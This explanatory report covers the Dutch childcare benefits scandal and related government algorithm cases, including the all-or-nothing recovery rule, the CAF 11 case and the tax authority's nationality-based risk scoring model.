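# Government algorithm scandals in the Netherlands: what happened, who apologised and what was paid

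## What are the Dutch algorithm scandals, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Dutch algorithm scandals are a series of cases, public since 2018, in which government bodies in the Netherlands used scores, profiles or lists to decide whom to distrust. The people selected usually could not see why and had little chance of contesting the decision. In the best known case, the childcare benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit. The cabinet resigned over it on 15 January 2021. Compensation has taken far longer. The twenty-second progress report on it, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), covers the period up to the end of 2025.

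Other cases concern student grants, welfare payments and policing. Some of the systems were statistical models, and others were a handful of rules. Much of the harm in the childcare benefits affair came from the way the Netherlands pays benefits and had little to do with computing, so the payment system is the easiest place to start.

### How a benefit becomes a debt

Since 2006 the Netherlands has helped households with the cost of health insurance, rent, children and childcare through four income-dependent benefits. About six million households receive at least one. The inspectorate that oversees the system (Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane) puts the 2026 total at more than eight million benefits, worth over €22 billion (*Het ongemak van complexiteit*, 2026).

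An applicant estimates their income for the year and supplies other details, such as their rent or who lives in the household. The government pays a monthly advance based on that estimate. After the year ends, it recalculates the benefit from the final figures, then pays any shortfall or reclaims any excess. The Benefits Service (Dienst Toeslagen), which now runs the system, tells recipients in its letters that it can only be sure of their annual income once the year is over.

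A hypothetical parent receives €1,000 a month towards childcare, or €12,000 over the year. If her income turns out higher than she estimated and her true entitlement was €10,800, she owes €1,200, which is unpleasant but manageable for many families. If an official instead concludes that she failed one of the conditions and had no entitlement, she owes the full €12,000, even though the money went to the childcare centre months ago. If this happens for three years, she owes €36,000.

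Childcare benefit can lead to debts of this size because it is the largest of the four benefits. It averaged €6,509 per recipient in 2024, compared with €1,291 for the healthcare benefit, according to *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), Panteia's evaluation for the Finance Ministry. High repayments are more common with rent benefit. Dienst Toeslagen's *Stand van de uitvoering 2025* (2025) reports that 9.7% of rent benefits for 2023 ended in a high repayment, compared with 5.8% of childcare benefits for 2022 (41,000 cases).

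People get the estimate wrong for ordinary reasons. The income that counts is not the annual figure on a payslip, and self-employed people may not know in January what they will earn that year. The inspectorate points out that the application form does not ask about savings, although having too much can disqualify people from three of the four benefits. For childcare benefit, parents must work or be in a recognised programme, such as a degree or a civic integration course, and officials mostly check this afterwards.

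A repayment demand is not an accusation of fraud, and most recipients never face a large one. Panteia found that in 2024, 92.9% of final awards led to no repayment above €500. The childcare benefits affair, however, arose because the tax authority treated groups of parents as suspects. For years, both the authority and the country's highest court for such disputes also read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole sum even after a small mistake. The court gave up that reading in October 2019.

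The advance system is still in place. Dienst Toeslagen's *Stand van de uitvoering 2026* (2026) calls repayments inherent in any system of advances. The cabinet plans to replace childcare benefit with a subsidy paid directly to childcare organisations, regardless of parents' income, and aims to start in 2029. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 6 July, the state secretary expected no large reform of the other benefits in the short term. The same letter shelved a trial that would have let people take only 80% of their advance and leave the rest to cover possible repayments, although about 68% of participants in a laboratory experiment used a similar option.

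### The bodies that recur

The tax authority, or Belastingdienst, collects taxes and until recently also paid and recovered benefits through a benefits branch. That branch is now the Benefits Service, a separate directorate-general of the Finance Ministry, though it still depends heavily on the tax authority's computer systems.

The cases also involve DUO (the Education Executive Agency), which pays student grants and loans; UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits to employees; and municipalities, which pay welfare to people with no other income. Municipalities investigate welfare fraud themselves, so a city such as Rotterdam or Amsterdam can build or buy its own risk model.

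Several institutions with quite different powers oversee them. The AP (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) is the data protection authority and also coordinates supervision of algorithms. The judicial division of the Council of State is the highest court for disputes about benefits such as childcare benefit. The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audits central government and makes recommendations to ministers. The National Ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies, and criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 parents in August 2017, a year before the affair became national news. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) gives opinions on discrimination and publishes guidance on avoiding it.

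### What counts as an algorithm

Dutch policy uses the word "algorithm" broadly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) defines it as any set of instructions that a computer carries out automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, defines it as a series of steps that a computer can carry out automatically.

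Machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from past data, falls under this definition. So does the following invented scoring rule:

- add two points if the applicant is under 25;
- add one point if the applicant moved house in the past year;
- send every application with three points to an inspector.

Many of the systems in these scandals are closer to those three lines than to artificial intelligence. For *Understanding algorithms*, the Court of Audit asked ministries for their most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms and found most of them relatively simple. It found this somewhat reassuring and concluded that their effect on private individuals was limited.

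The Algemene Rekenkamer was less reassuring a year later, when it warned in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) that simple algorithms can affect citizens just as much as complicated ones. It tested nine algorithms, seven of them technically simple, and six of the nine did not fully meet its standards. The Court had deliberately chosen algorithms with a large impact and a high chance of misuse, so the proportion cannot be applied to government as a whole. The earlier survey was also limited because it relied on what ministries reported, and virtually all of them admitted to the Court that they had no complete list of the algorithms they used.

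### Profiles, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

Risk profiling means deciding whom to check by using personal characteristics to estimate who is more likely to break a rule. The full version of *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), guidance from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), adds the condition that officials have no concrete information that the person has done anything wrong. Checking all claimants under 25 is therefore risk profiling, but following up a tip about a named claimant is not.

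A risk profile can exist without a computer, in a paper manual or a spoken instruction, and it can consist of a single criterion. One of the institute's examples is the Marechaussee, the military police who carry out immigration checks. The Hague Court of Appeal ruled in February 2023 that their policy of using ethnicity as one factor in choosing whom to stop was discriminatory.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or nationality. For example, a benefits office would discriminate directly if it inspected every application from a foreign national but only one in fifty of the rest. The protected characteristic is written into the rule, so anyone who reads the rule can see it.

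Indirect discrimination, which is harder to spot, occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a city has 1,000 applicants, of whom 240 have a migration background. The office checks all 100 applicants in one postcode, 60 of whom have a migration background. Although the rule is based only on address, the office checks 25% of applicants with a migration background (60 of 240) and about 5% of the others (40 of 760).

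The postcode in this example is a proxy, meaning a permitted characteristic that correlates with a protected one. The short version of the guidance, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), lists many other proxies that researchers and courts have identified, including language skills, income, family composition and a recently issued citizen service number. Removing nationality from a model does little good if several of these proxies remain.

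According to the institute, nothing can justify a risk profile that uses race directly, and a profile may use nationality only where citizenship is relevant to the rule that officials are enforcing. An indirect distinction can be lawful, but only if the enforcing agency proves that the aim is legitimate, that the profile catches substantially more violations than random checks would, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the gain outweighs the harm. The institute says profiling does not always beat random selection, so an agency that never ran random checks for comparison has a poor defence.

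### Choosing whom to check, and deciding what happens next

Public bodies often defend a risk model by saying that it only selects cases and that an official makes the decision. In an answer to members of parliament about Rotterdam's welfare model, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the government repeated the city's position that the algorithm estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud. The distinction is real, but how far it excuses the use of such a model is a separate question.

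One of the nine systems in the Court of Audit's 2022 study shows how the two steps fit together. During the coronavirus crisis, a government agency paid grants to businesses that had lost revenue. Its risk model compared each application with other government records, such as tax returns. If the model rated an application low-risk, the computer approved the grant without any official looking at it, and the money arrived within five days. If it rated the application high-risk, an official examined the file, sometimes asked for more documents, and then granted or refused the application. The only decisions the computer made by itself were therefore approvals.

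A fair decision by officials cannot make up for an unfair selection, though that arrangement is probably safe for many applicants. If one applicant in ten in the invented city has made a mistake, whatever their background, then 24 people with a migration background and 76 others have made one. The postcode check finds ten of these mistakes, six of them by people with a migration background. Even if officials judge all ten cases correctly, six of the 24 people with a migration background have to pay, compared with four of the 76 others.

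The results can then mislead the office itself. People with a migration background are 24% of applicants but account for 60% of the mistakes it has found, which looks like a reason to check them more. The institute warns that extra checks distort the statistics, which then reinforce prejudice about the group.

People often cannot object at this first stage because they do not know they have been selected. They can challenge a repayment demand, since it is a formal decision, but the institute notes that people under inspection often cannot find out whether or how they were selected.

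Officials still select childcare benefit files for manual checks, but on a different basis. In a letter of July 2026, the Finance Ministry said that they choose from files where no outside data confirm that the parents work, and that a foreign connection is not in itself a factor. It added that computers can confirm work less often when an application has a foreign connection. Such families could therefore still end up in the pool more often. The criterion is at least closely linked to the rule being enforced, unlike a postcode.

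An agency could also select cases at random and still ruin families by demanding back every euro over a missing signature. In the childcare benefits affair, both the selection of cases and the recovery of money went wrong, so the scoring model explains only part of what happened to the parents.

### The main cases

The table lists the cases with the longest public record. Systems at Amsterdam's welfare office, UWV, the probation service and the visa office have also come under scrutiny.

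| Body | System | Years in use | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Fraud hunt in childcare benefit, with a risk classification model and FSV, an internal register of people linked to suspected fraud | Wrongful accusations between 2005 and 2019 | Ombudsman's report in 2017, press reports from September 2018 | Cabinet resigned in January 2021; compensation followed |
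| Several bodies, including UWV and the tax authority | SyRI, a scheme for combining government data to flag possible fraud | Until 2020 | Court case against the state | In February 2020 a court found that the SyRI legislation violated privacy rights |
| DUO | Risk profile for checks on grants to students living away from home | Until 2023 | Press investigation in 2023 | Follow-up research confirmed indirect discrimination in May 2024 |
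| Municipality of Rotterdam | Model estimating the risk of welfare fraud | In use in 2021 | Report by the city's own audit office in 2021 | Concern about biased results, questions in parliament |
| Police | CAS, which predicts where and when the risk of incidents is high | In use in 2022 | Already public; the Court of Audit tested it in 2022 | One of nine algorithms in an audit that six did not fully pass |

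## How did the tax authority come to treat thousands of parents as fraudsters?

The hunt for fraud in childcare benefit took off after Dutch media revealed in the spring of 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The system of paying benefits in advance was easy to cheat because the tax authority sometimes didn't check claims until five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, traces this partly to the poor computer system that the benefits branch used until 2011.

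Two coalition agreements had already promised tougher enforcement, and the "Bulgarian fraud" made it urgent. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, went with two of its top officials to tell staff in person that enough was enough. In June the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The benefits branch got €25 million for extra checks, but it had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. This gave it a financial reason to find mistakes, and its managers ran it on this basis until 2019.

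Weekers warned parliament that honest people would notice the stricter checks and might, for example, wait longer for their money. In late 2013 the ministerial committee also softened its message in a letter that separated deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action. By then the tax authority's campaign was well under way, and the ministers had almost no influence over it.

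### Reaching parents through their childcare agency

In the summer of 2013 the tax authority set up CAF (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*), a team to tackle "facilitators", people who organise fraud on a large scale. For childcare benefit, its targets were suspicious childcare centres and childminding agencies. A childminding agency matches parents with a childminder, who usually looks after the children in her own home. The parents pay the agency, which passes on the childminder's share.

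CAF investigated agencies, but parents bore most of the consequences. Once the team raised a suspicion, the benefits branch could stop payments to every family that used the agency. Senior officials knew this would hit innocent people. They spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20% were not. The House of Representatives committee found no figures to support that assumption. In 2015 the officials made a note to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the 20%. It stayed on their list of action points for a long time and then disappeared.

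The Ministry of Social Affairs, which made childcare policy, targeted parents more openly. In late 2013 it started a project to force bad childminding agencies out of business. One method was to stop the benefits of parents with errors in their records, so that the agencies would lose their income. The officials who drew up the plan called these people "parents committing fraud", although they also wrote that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets.

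In the CAF cases, suspicion of one agency was enough for the tax authority to select everyone who used it, so these cases did not depend on the authority's scoring model.

### CAF 11

The CAF 11 case, which concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven, eventually exposed this treatment of parents. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a detailed reconstruction by the National Ombudsman's investigators, sets out what the tax authority did to about 232 families. The agency supplied that number, which the tax authority could neither confirm nor deny.

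In November 2013 inspectors paid surprise visits to twenty of the agency's childminders. Many had missing timesheets, or timesheets that seemed wrong. The inspectors advised the tax authority to invite each parent in to show their documents, which would have been a sensible next step. Other inspectors went through the agency's books in May 2014 and came away with more doubts, but no firm conclusion about any family's benefit. Between them, the two inspections had covered only 20 to 30 individual files. On 9 July 2014 the tax authority nevertheless entered an end date of 1 September for the whole group. The parents then received five letters:

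- 15 July: they would receive no more childcare benefit for 2014.
- 21 July: they should come in with evidence.
- 21 August: a formal decision limited their benefit to January through August.
- 20 October: they had no right to childcare benefit for any part of 2014.
- 21 November: a second formal decision confirmed this.

The law required officials to ask for documents first and then, if necessary, send a reminder. They could suspend payments if they had a concrete reason for suspicion, and could end the benefit only after establishing that the parent was not entitled to it. In CAF 11, officials ended the benefit first, without sending a reminder or suspending payments. They told the Ombudsman that asking for documents first would have given parents an opportunity to "create" evidence.

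Many parents brought everything on the list to a tax office. One counter clerk noted that a couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing. But the benefits branch, which instructed its staff to promise nothing, gave no parent a second chance to supply documents, and its letters did not specify which payments or papers were missing.

Stopping the benefit also created new grounds for reclaiming it. From September, many of these families could not pay the hundreds of euros a month that childcare cost them. The tax authority decided that parents who stopped paying had also lost their right to the benefit for January through August, and it reclaimed that money too. In many cases it also reclaimed benefits for 2012 or 2013. When parents tried to apply again from 1 September, the computer rejected the date. The tax authority later explained that it would have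 accepted an application from 2 September, but it had deliberately not told anyone.

The parents filed 390 objections, and the tax authority missed the legal deadline for 41% of them, by an average of eighteen months. According to the House of Representatives committee, officials consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. The tax authority continued to treat the agency's clients as suspects.

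### All or nothing

Childcare benefit covers part of the bill, and parents pay the rest as their own contribution. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who paid only part of that contribution lost the benefit for the entire year. The tax authority applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

In an illustrative case, a mother has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and should contribute the other €2,000, but she pays only €1,500. The tax authority reclaims the whole €10,000. If she falls €500 short in each of three years, she owes €30,000.

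The tax authority could have applied either of two milder rules. It could have awarded benefit in proportion to the costs she had paid. She paid €11,500 of €12,000, so she would have been entitled to €9,583 and had to return €417. It could also have reclaimed only the missing contribution.

| Rule | Debt after one year | Debt after three years |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €10,000 | €30,000 |
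| Benefit in proportion to costs paid | €417 | €1,250 |
| Missing contribution only | €500 | €1,500 |

The rule was hardest on the poorest parents, who receive the most benefit and so had the most to pay back.

### "Intent or gross negligence"

People who could not repay a benefit debt at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority based the monthly amount on what they could afford. After two years they no longer had to make payments, but for another three years the authority could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds.

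The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*). The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the mother with a debt of €30,000, that comes to €1,250 a month, the same amount she would have owed in total under a proportional rule.

If a parent missed an instalment, the tax authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and in general it never had to stop pursuing the debt. The label could also shut her out of debt counselling, and other organisations treated people who had it as fraudsters.

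Officials gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A common reason was that a parent had been late in reporting the end of childcare. About two thirds of requests for a personal plan failed because of the label, and in many cases no second official looked at the decision. In 2020 Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, told parliament that 94% of the labels examined in a random check did not meet current standards. This shows that the tax authority usually could not justify a decision with such severe consequences. It does not prove that 94% of the parents were honest, because some labels failed the check when officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not given them to the parent.

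An internal memo from February 2016 contained a proposal to apply the label, without any check, to everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that officials could clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The mother in the example would have met that threshold after one year. When the House of Representatives committee reported in December 2020, it did not know whether anyone had acted on the proposal.

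### Did the law require full recovery?

The tax authority itself chose to pay nothing to parents who had not paid their contribution, although officials told ministers for years that they had no choice. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero for these parents. He replied that it could reduce the benefit, that a proportional award was possible and that it should judge each case on its merits. He described the strict reading, under which parents would get nothing, only as "arguable". The tax authority chose that reading because it believed these parents were committing fraud, and then sought a court ruling to confirm it.

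The Council of State let the strict reading stand and later accepted it for administrative errors too, which made the policy very hard to change. In late 2012 Weekers wanted to let clients of one agency, De Appelbloesem, pay only their missing contributions. On 19 December the court upheld full recovery, and his officials advised him that he no longer had a legal alternative. Two years later the tax authority itself proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported the idea. Officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the rules, and neither Wiebes nor their own minister, Lodewijk Asscher, pursued the proposal.

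Lawmakers share the blame. Article 26 of the 2005 benefits law requires recipients to repay the reclaimed amount in full, but it doesn't specify how officials should calculate that amount. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, said the legislature had contributed to the all-or-nothing approach by failing to provide a clear interpretation of the article. The law also lacked a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, in its separate role as an adviser on legislation, had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet refused, essentially because it wanted the benefits branch to operate mechanically.

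The law was unclear, but it did not require full recovery. The 2020 committee found no sign in the bill or in its passage through parliament that legislators had wanted the all-or-nothing approach, and it concluded that the courts had helped to enforce the rules more harshly than the law prescribed. The strongest evidence is that the court later reached a different result from the same law. On 23 October 2019, it ended the all-or-nothing approach and held that the tax authority could consider whether a repayment was proportionate, even though parliament had not amended the relevant rules since 2005. The cabinet introduced proportional awards two months later.

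### What happened to the families

Some CAF 11 parents kept their children in childcare and ran up a debt with the agency, while others took their children out and had to look after them themselves. One parent told the Ombudsman's investigators that, when asked whether the family wanted a second child, they could think only of having to apply for childcare benefit again.

Many families in the wider affair were in debt for years. Parents lost jobs, relationships broke down and some families lost their homes. Some parents also lost their children to the care system. This became a political issue only in September 2021, after a newspaper column about one mother and her daughter. More than a year earlier, *De Telegraaf* had reported on Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague who had to repay €40,000 in two years. She became depressed, and the authorities placed her 13-year-old son elsewhere. She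 had no contact with him for four months. The article prompted no questions in parliament, according to *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report on these placements by the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen.

The commission gives two official figures. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) estimated that 2,090 children of recognised victims were taken into care between January 2015 and June 2022, about 3.1% of the victims' children. The Justice Ministry's count, from December 2024, is 3,532 children for whom a judge authorised a placement. The CBS estimate starts in 2015 because nobody kept central records before then, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer.

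Neither figure shows how many children were taken into care because of the affair. Both leave out placements without a court order, including those that parents accepted under pressure. The ministry's figure also includes children who went to live with their other parent or with relatives. The ministry did not know when each placement took place, so some may have come before the tax authority wronged the parents.

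CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) is the main attempt to measure whether the affair caused more child protection measures, such as supervision at home or the loss of parental authority. CBS matched just under 5,000 victims whom the tax authority had first wronged between 2012 and 2018 with similar parents who had received childcare benefit without becoming victims. It then checked whether a judge had imposed a measure on the family in the following three years. Victims' families had already faced such measures more often than other families before the tax authority wronged them, which CBS attributed to characteristics such as low income and single parenthood. It found no evidence that the affair had led to more measures on average.

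The study has large gaps. CBS had more than 25,000 recognised victims on file but could use fewer than a fifth of them, mainly because it lacked a usable date of harm for the rest. It did not know how much anyone owed, so a parent who owed €1,500 counted the same as one who owed €50,000. CBS also overstated its result at first, writing in a summary heading that being a victim did not increase the chance of a child protection measure. In January 2023 it changed this to "no evidence found", according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*.

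Two years later, in a letter included in the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), CBS said it had no data from which to derive a reliable starting date for the harm to each parent. The 2022 comparison relied on such a date, though CBS had called it only the best indication available. The study is still some evidence against a large average effect, but it is of little use for judging the effect on families who had the largest debts.

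The commission formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents about their experiences and studied case files. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the affair had damaged the home situation so badly that a placement eventually followed. Many of these families had lived quietly beforehand or had kept their problems under control. Their accounts make it hard to believe that the affair played no part, but they cannot show what share of all placements it caused, because the commission had no comparison group.

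The Dutch judiciary, de Rechtspraak, commissioned a study of its own decisions to remove children from their parents. The legal news site Advocatie reported that financial problems were never the only reason for a removal and that other reasons were more prominent. The researchers could not tell from the court files how far debt had caused or worsened those other reasons. For instance, a judge who removed a child because of a parent's depression might not have known that the depression began with a tax demand.

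### How it came out

In February 2016 the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, prompted the first outside investigation by complaining to the Ombudsman about seven unanswered objections she had filed for three CAF 11 clients. She also pointed out that the tax authority had cut off every family at the agency. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in one parent's case that the tax authority had ignored the rules for suspending payments, and that the parent was entitled to benefit for January through August 2014.

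That month Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who worked as technical coordinator in the benefits branch, wrote a memo to its management team. She set out the mistakes in CAF 11 and advised compensating the parents. The managers decided to keep investigating parents one by one before making any offer, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo.

The Ombudsman's report followed on 9 August. In it, Van den Berg and colleagues concluded that the tax authority had in effect declared all 232 families guilty when it stopped their benefits. They recommended an apology and compensation for the distress. The tax authority offered apologies only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit, and left them to claim damages themselves.

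Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, had meanwhile submitted written questions about the stopped benefits. Wiebes answered them on 14 September, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2017). That month he also told MPs there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. Three years later, under oath, he called this answer idiotic.

His successor, Menno Snel, regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case that was largely resolved. Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, kept asking questions. From the autumn of 2018, the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published detailed reports on what had happened to the families. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, one MP demanded to know whether the tax authority had also broken the law in another case, CAF 16. In March 2019 Snel promised an audit of the other cases. On 4 June, after more questions from the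 two outlets, he learned how weak the grounds for suspecting the CAF 11 parents had been.

Even then, the tax authority kept collecting debts from parents in the other CAF cases, with Snel's consent. In August Leijten's party presented a collection of parents' complaints, and in October the House's finance committee demanded information about the "intent or gross negligence" label. Under pressure from the House, Snel suspended forced collection in early November. On 14 November an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the tax authority had shown institutional bias in CAF 11. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 parents by then included in the case had received compensation.

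Palmen's memo took longer to become public. The government initially withheld its most important parts from the House, and released the full text only after someone read her legal advice aloud at a public hearing in November 2020. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents, and signed the progress report sent to parliament in February 2026 (Palmen, 2026).

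## What did the tax authority's scoring model and fraud register do, and how much harm did they cause?

From 2013 the tax authority ran two data systems alongside the CAF investigations. One was a risk classification model, which scored applications for childcare and rent benefit to help officials decide which ones to check by hand. The other was the fraud register FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*). The AP found that the authority had broken privacy law with both systems and fined it for each. The model made checks more likely for people without Dutch nationality, which the AP called discriminatory. But at most about a fifth of the recognised victims of the childcare benefits affair appear among the people the model selected from 2014 to 2019, and no study has established how many of them it harmed.

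### How an application got its score

MPs demanded to see the model after Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) accused the tax authority of racial profiling. In November 2021 the Ministry of Finance replied that it could not easily turn the software into readable documents. It instead sent an explanation of how the model worked, with more than seventy attachments.

Every month, before paying out benefits, the tax authority used a computer to draft decisions from the latest details of people's income, household and costs. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the model gave each draft for childcare or rent benefit a score from 0 to 1, with a score close to 1 meaning a high risk of error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

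Officials started with the highest scores and checked as many applications as they had staff for, so no fixed score made an applicant suspect. A second automatic filter removed cases in which a check would interfere with other work, such as a pending objection.

The score combined dozens of indicators. For childcare benefit, they included the type of childcare, its distance from the family's home, the applicant's income and benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. The software compared past applications that officials had found correct with ones they had found incorrect. If errors were more common among parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare, for example, it could use 10 kilometres as a cut-off. It gave more weight to indicators that separated the two groups more clearly.

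A small parental contribution was one indicator that often counted heavily. Parents on low incomes pay the smallest contributions, so this probably steered checks towards poorer families.

### Learning from earlier checks

The first training examples came mostly from applications that staff had already checked by hand. Staff later added the results of checks that the model had prompted and some applications picked at random. Each time they updated the model with new examples, the weights changed and some indicators dropped out.

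The weights were the "self-learning" part of the model, because the software calculated them. Amnesty International defines a self-learning algorithm as one that can change how it works without programmers making explicit changes. That fairly describes the weights, but the model did not change entirely by itself, because staff supplied the examples and sometimes added or removed an indicator.

A model trained on past checks can give higher scores to people in groups that officials already suspected. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants each submit one application, and 100 applications in each group are incorrect. Officials check 200 Dutch applications at random and find 20 errors. They also check 200 foreign applications, chosen because of tips about a dubious childcare agency, and find 40. The error rate among the checked applications is 10% for Dutch applicants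 and 20% for foreign ones, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained on these checks will give foreign applicants higher scores, and officials will check more of them.

New checks can correct this kind of mistake if officials judge the applications fairly, but the tax authority's results were a poor measure of who had made an error. An official analysis of 2014 to 2019, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, counts 18,306 childcare cases in which officials wrote to ask for evidence. In 7,946 of them, they received none. In 6,699 cases, they asked for evidence, sent no reminder and ended the benefit. Some of these parents may have missed a letter or struggled to read it. Their applications would probably still have gone into the training data as incorrect.

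### Dutch nationality: yes or no

Staff said they included nationality in the model because the Bulgarian fraud was in the news when they built it and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The indicator recorded only whether someone was Dutch. A person with both a Dutch and a Turkish passport counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator. After the benefits branch explained it, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

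Not being Dutch raised the score, but by less over the years, because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals. The tax authority removed the nationality indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, because it no longer helped much to predict errors.

The model was still not neutral, because it contained proxies for nationality. One was how long the applicant had held a citizen service number, since an adult with a new number is usually an immigrant. In its own privacy assessment, the tax authority described the purpose of this measure as finding out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The Ministry of Finance first drew parliament's attention to the link with nationality in April 2022.

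In the same letter, the ministry stressed that nationality alone could never lead to a check. It said the people selected differed from other recipients in so many ways that changing one characteristic would probably have left them in the highest risk group. That may be true in the typical case, but one extra indicator could put an applicant who was just below the cut-off above it.

Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those officials checked. The ministry said this was partly because people with low incomes receive the highest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that EU equality directives do not protect people against unequal treatment based on income, so a model that singles out poor parents can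 do a lot of damage without breaking those rules.

### What happened after selection

The caseworker who received an application knew neither the score nor the reason for it. The head of the tax authority, Uijlenbroek (2019), told the AP in *Uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* that caseworkers did not know why the system had picked a case. This may have kept the score from influencing their judgment, but it also meant they could not tell a parent what had prompted the check. When the benefits branch tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021, it gave caseworkers the reason for each selection and had them tell the applicant.

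New applicants who were selected sometimes had to wait several months for their first payment. Existing recipients who were selected kept their old amount while officials considered an increase. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of payments, but that is true only of new applicants.

The check itself often had serious consequences. The official data analysis gives these results for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019:

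| Result of the check | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 1,813 | 7% |

On average, these parents had a benefit of €9,971 before the check and lost €4,488 of it. In 4,742 cases they lost more than €10,000. Of the 20,022 people selected for a childcare benefit check, 2,023 (about one in ten) later received the "intent or gross negligence" label.

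Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 63% of cases. That figure shows how often a check cost someone money, but it is much weaker evidence that applicants were in the wrong or that the model was good at finding errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a trivial mistake could end in a stopped benefit, and the ministry admitted that the tax authority had wrongly corrected benefits when it failed to record documents properly.

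The Benefits Service later found no sign that officials had treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by its staff, compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large. When parents had not fully answered a request for evidence, officials sent a reminder in 32% of the model's cases (71 of 221) and 7% of the others (14 of 197). They also telephoned more often in the model's cases. Two outside professors reviewed the study's method and results.

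This is fairly good evidence that a high score did not lead to an especially harsh procedure. It is less reassuring about the effect on parents, because the other group had also come from a "high risk" selection, which used some of the same prepared data as the model. Officials also rarely reminded anyone in that group. The researchers did not examine whether the model's selections were justified. Their comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, so the results provide little evidence about the roughly 60,000 people the model selected for rent benefit checks.

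### The AP's findings on nationality

The AP received a tip about the use of dual nationality in April 2017. That July the tax authority told it that it had no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits branch conceded that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020, sets out three violations:

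- The tax authority kept the second nationality of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. According to the trade publication Computable, its systems still held data on 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018.
- It used nationality as an indicator in the model, although it could have used less intrusive data.
- It used nationality to look for organised fraud.

The third practice did not require a scoring model. In July 2013, for example, an official requested monthly data on the nationality of all applicants so that staff could spot sudden increases in any group. The AP could not establish how long this went on because an employee had deleted the results. Amnesty International described another case, in which a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

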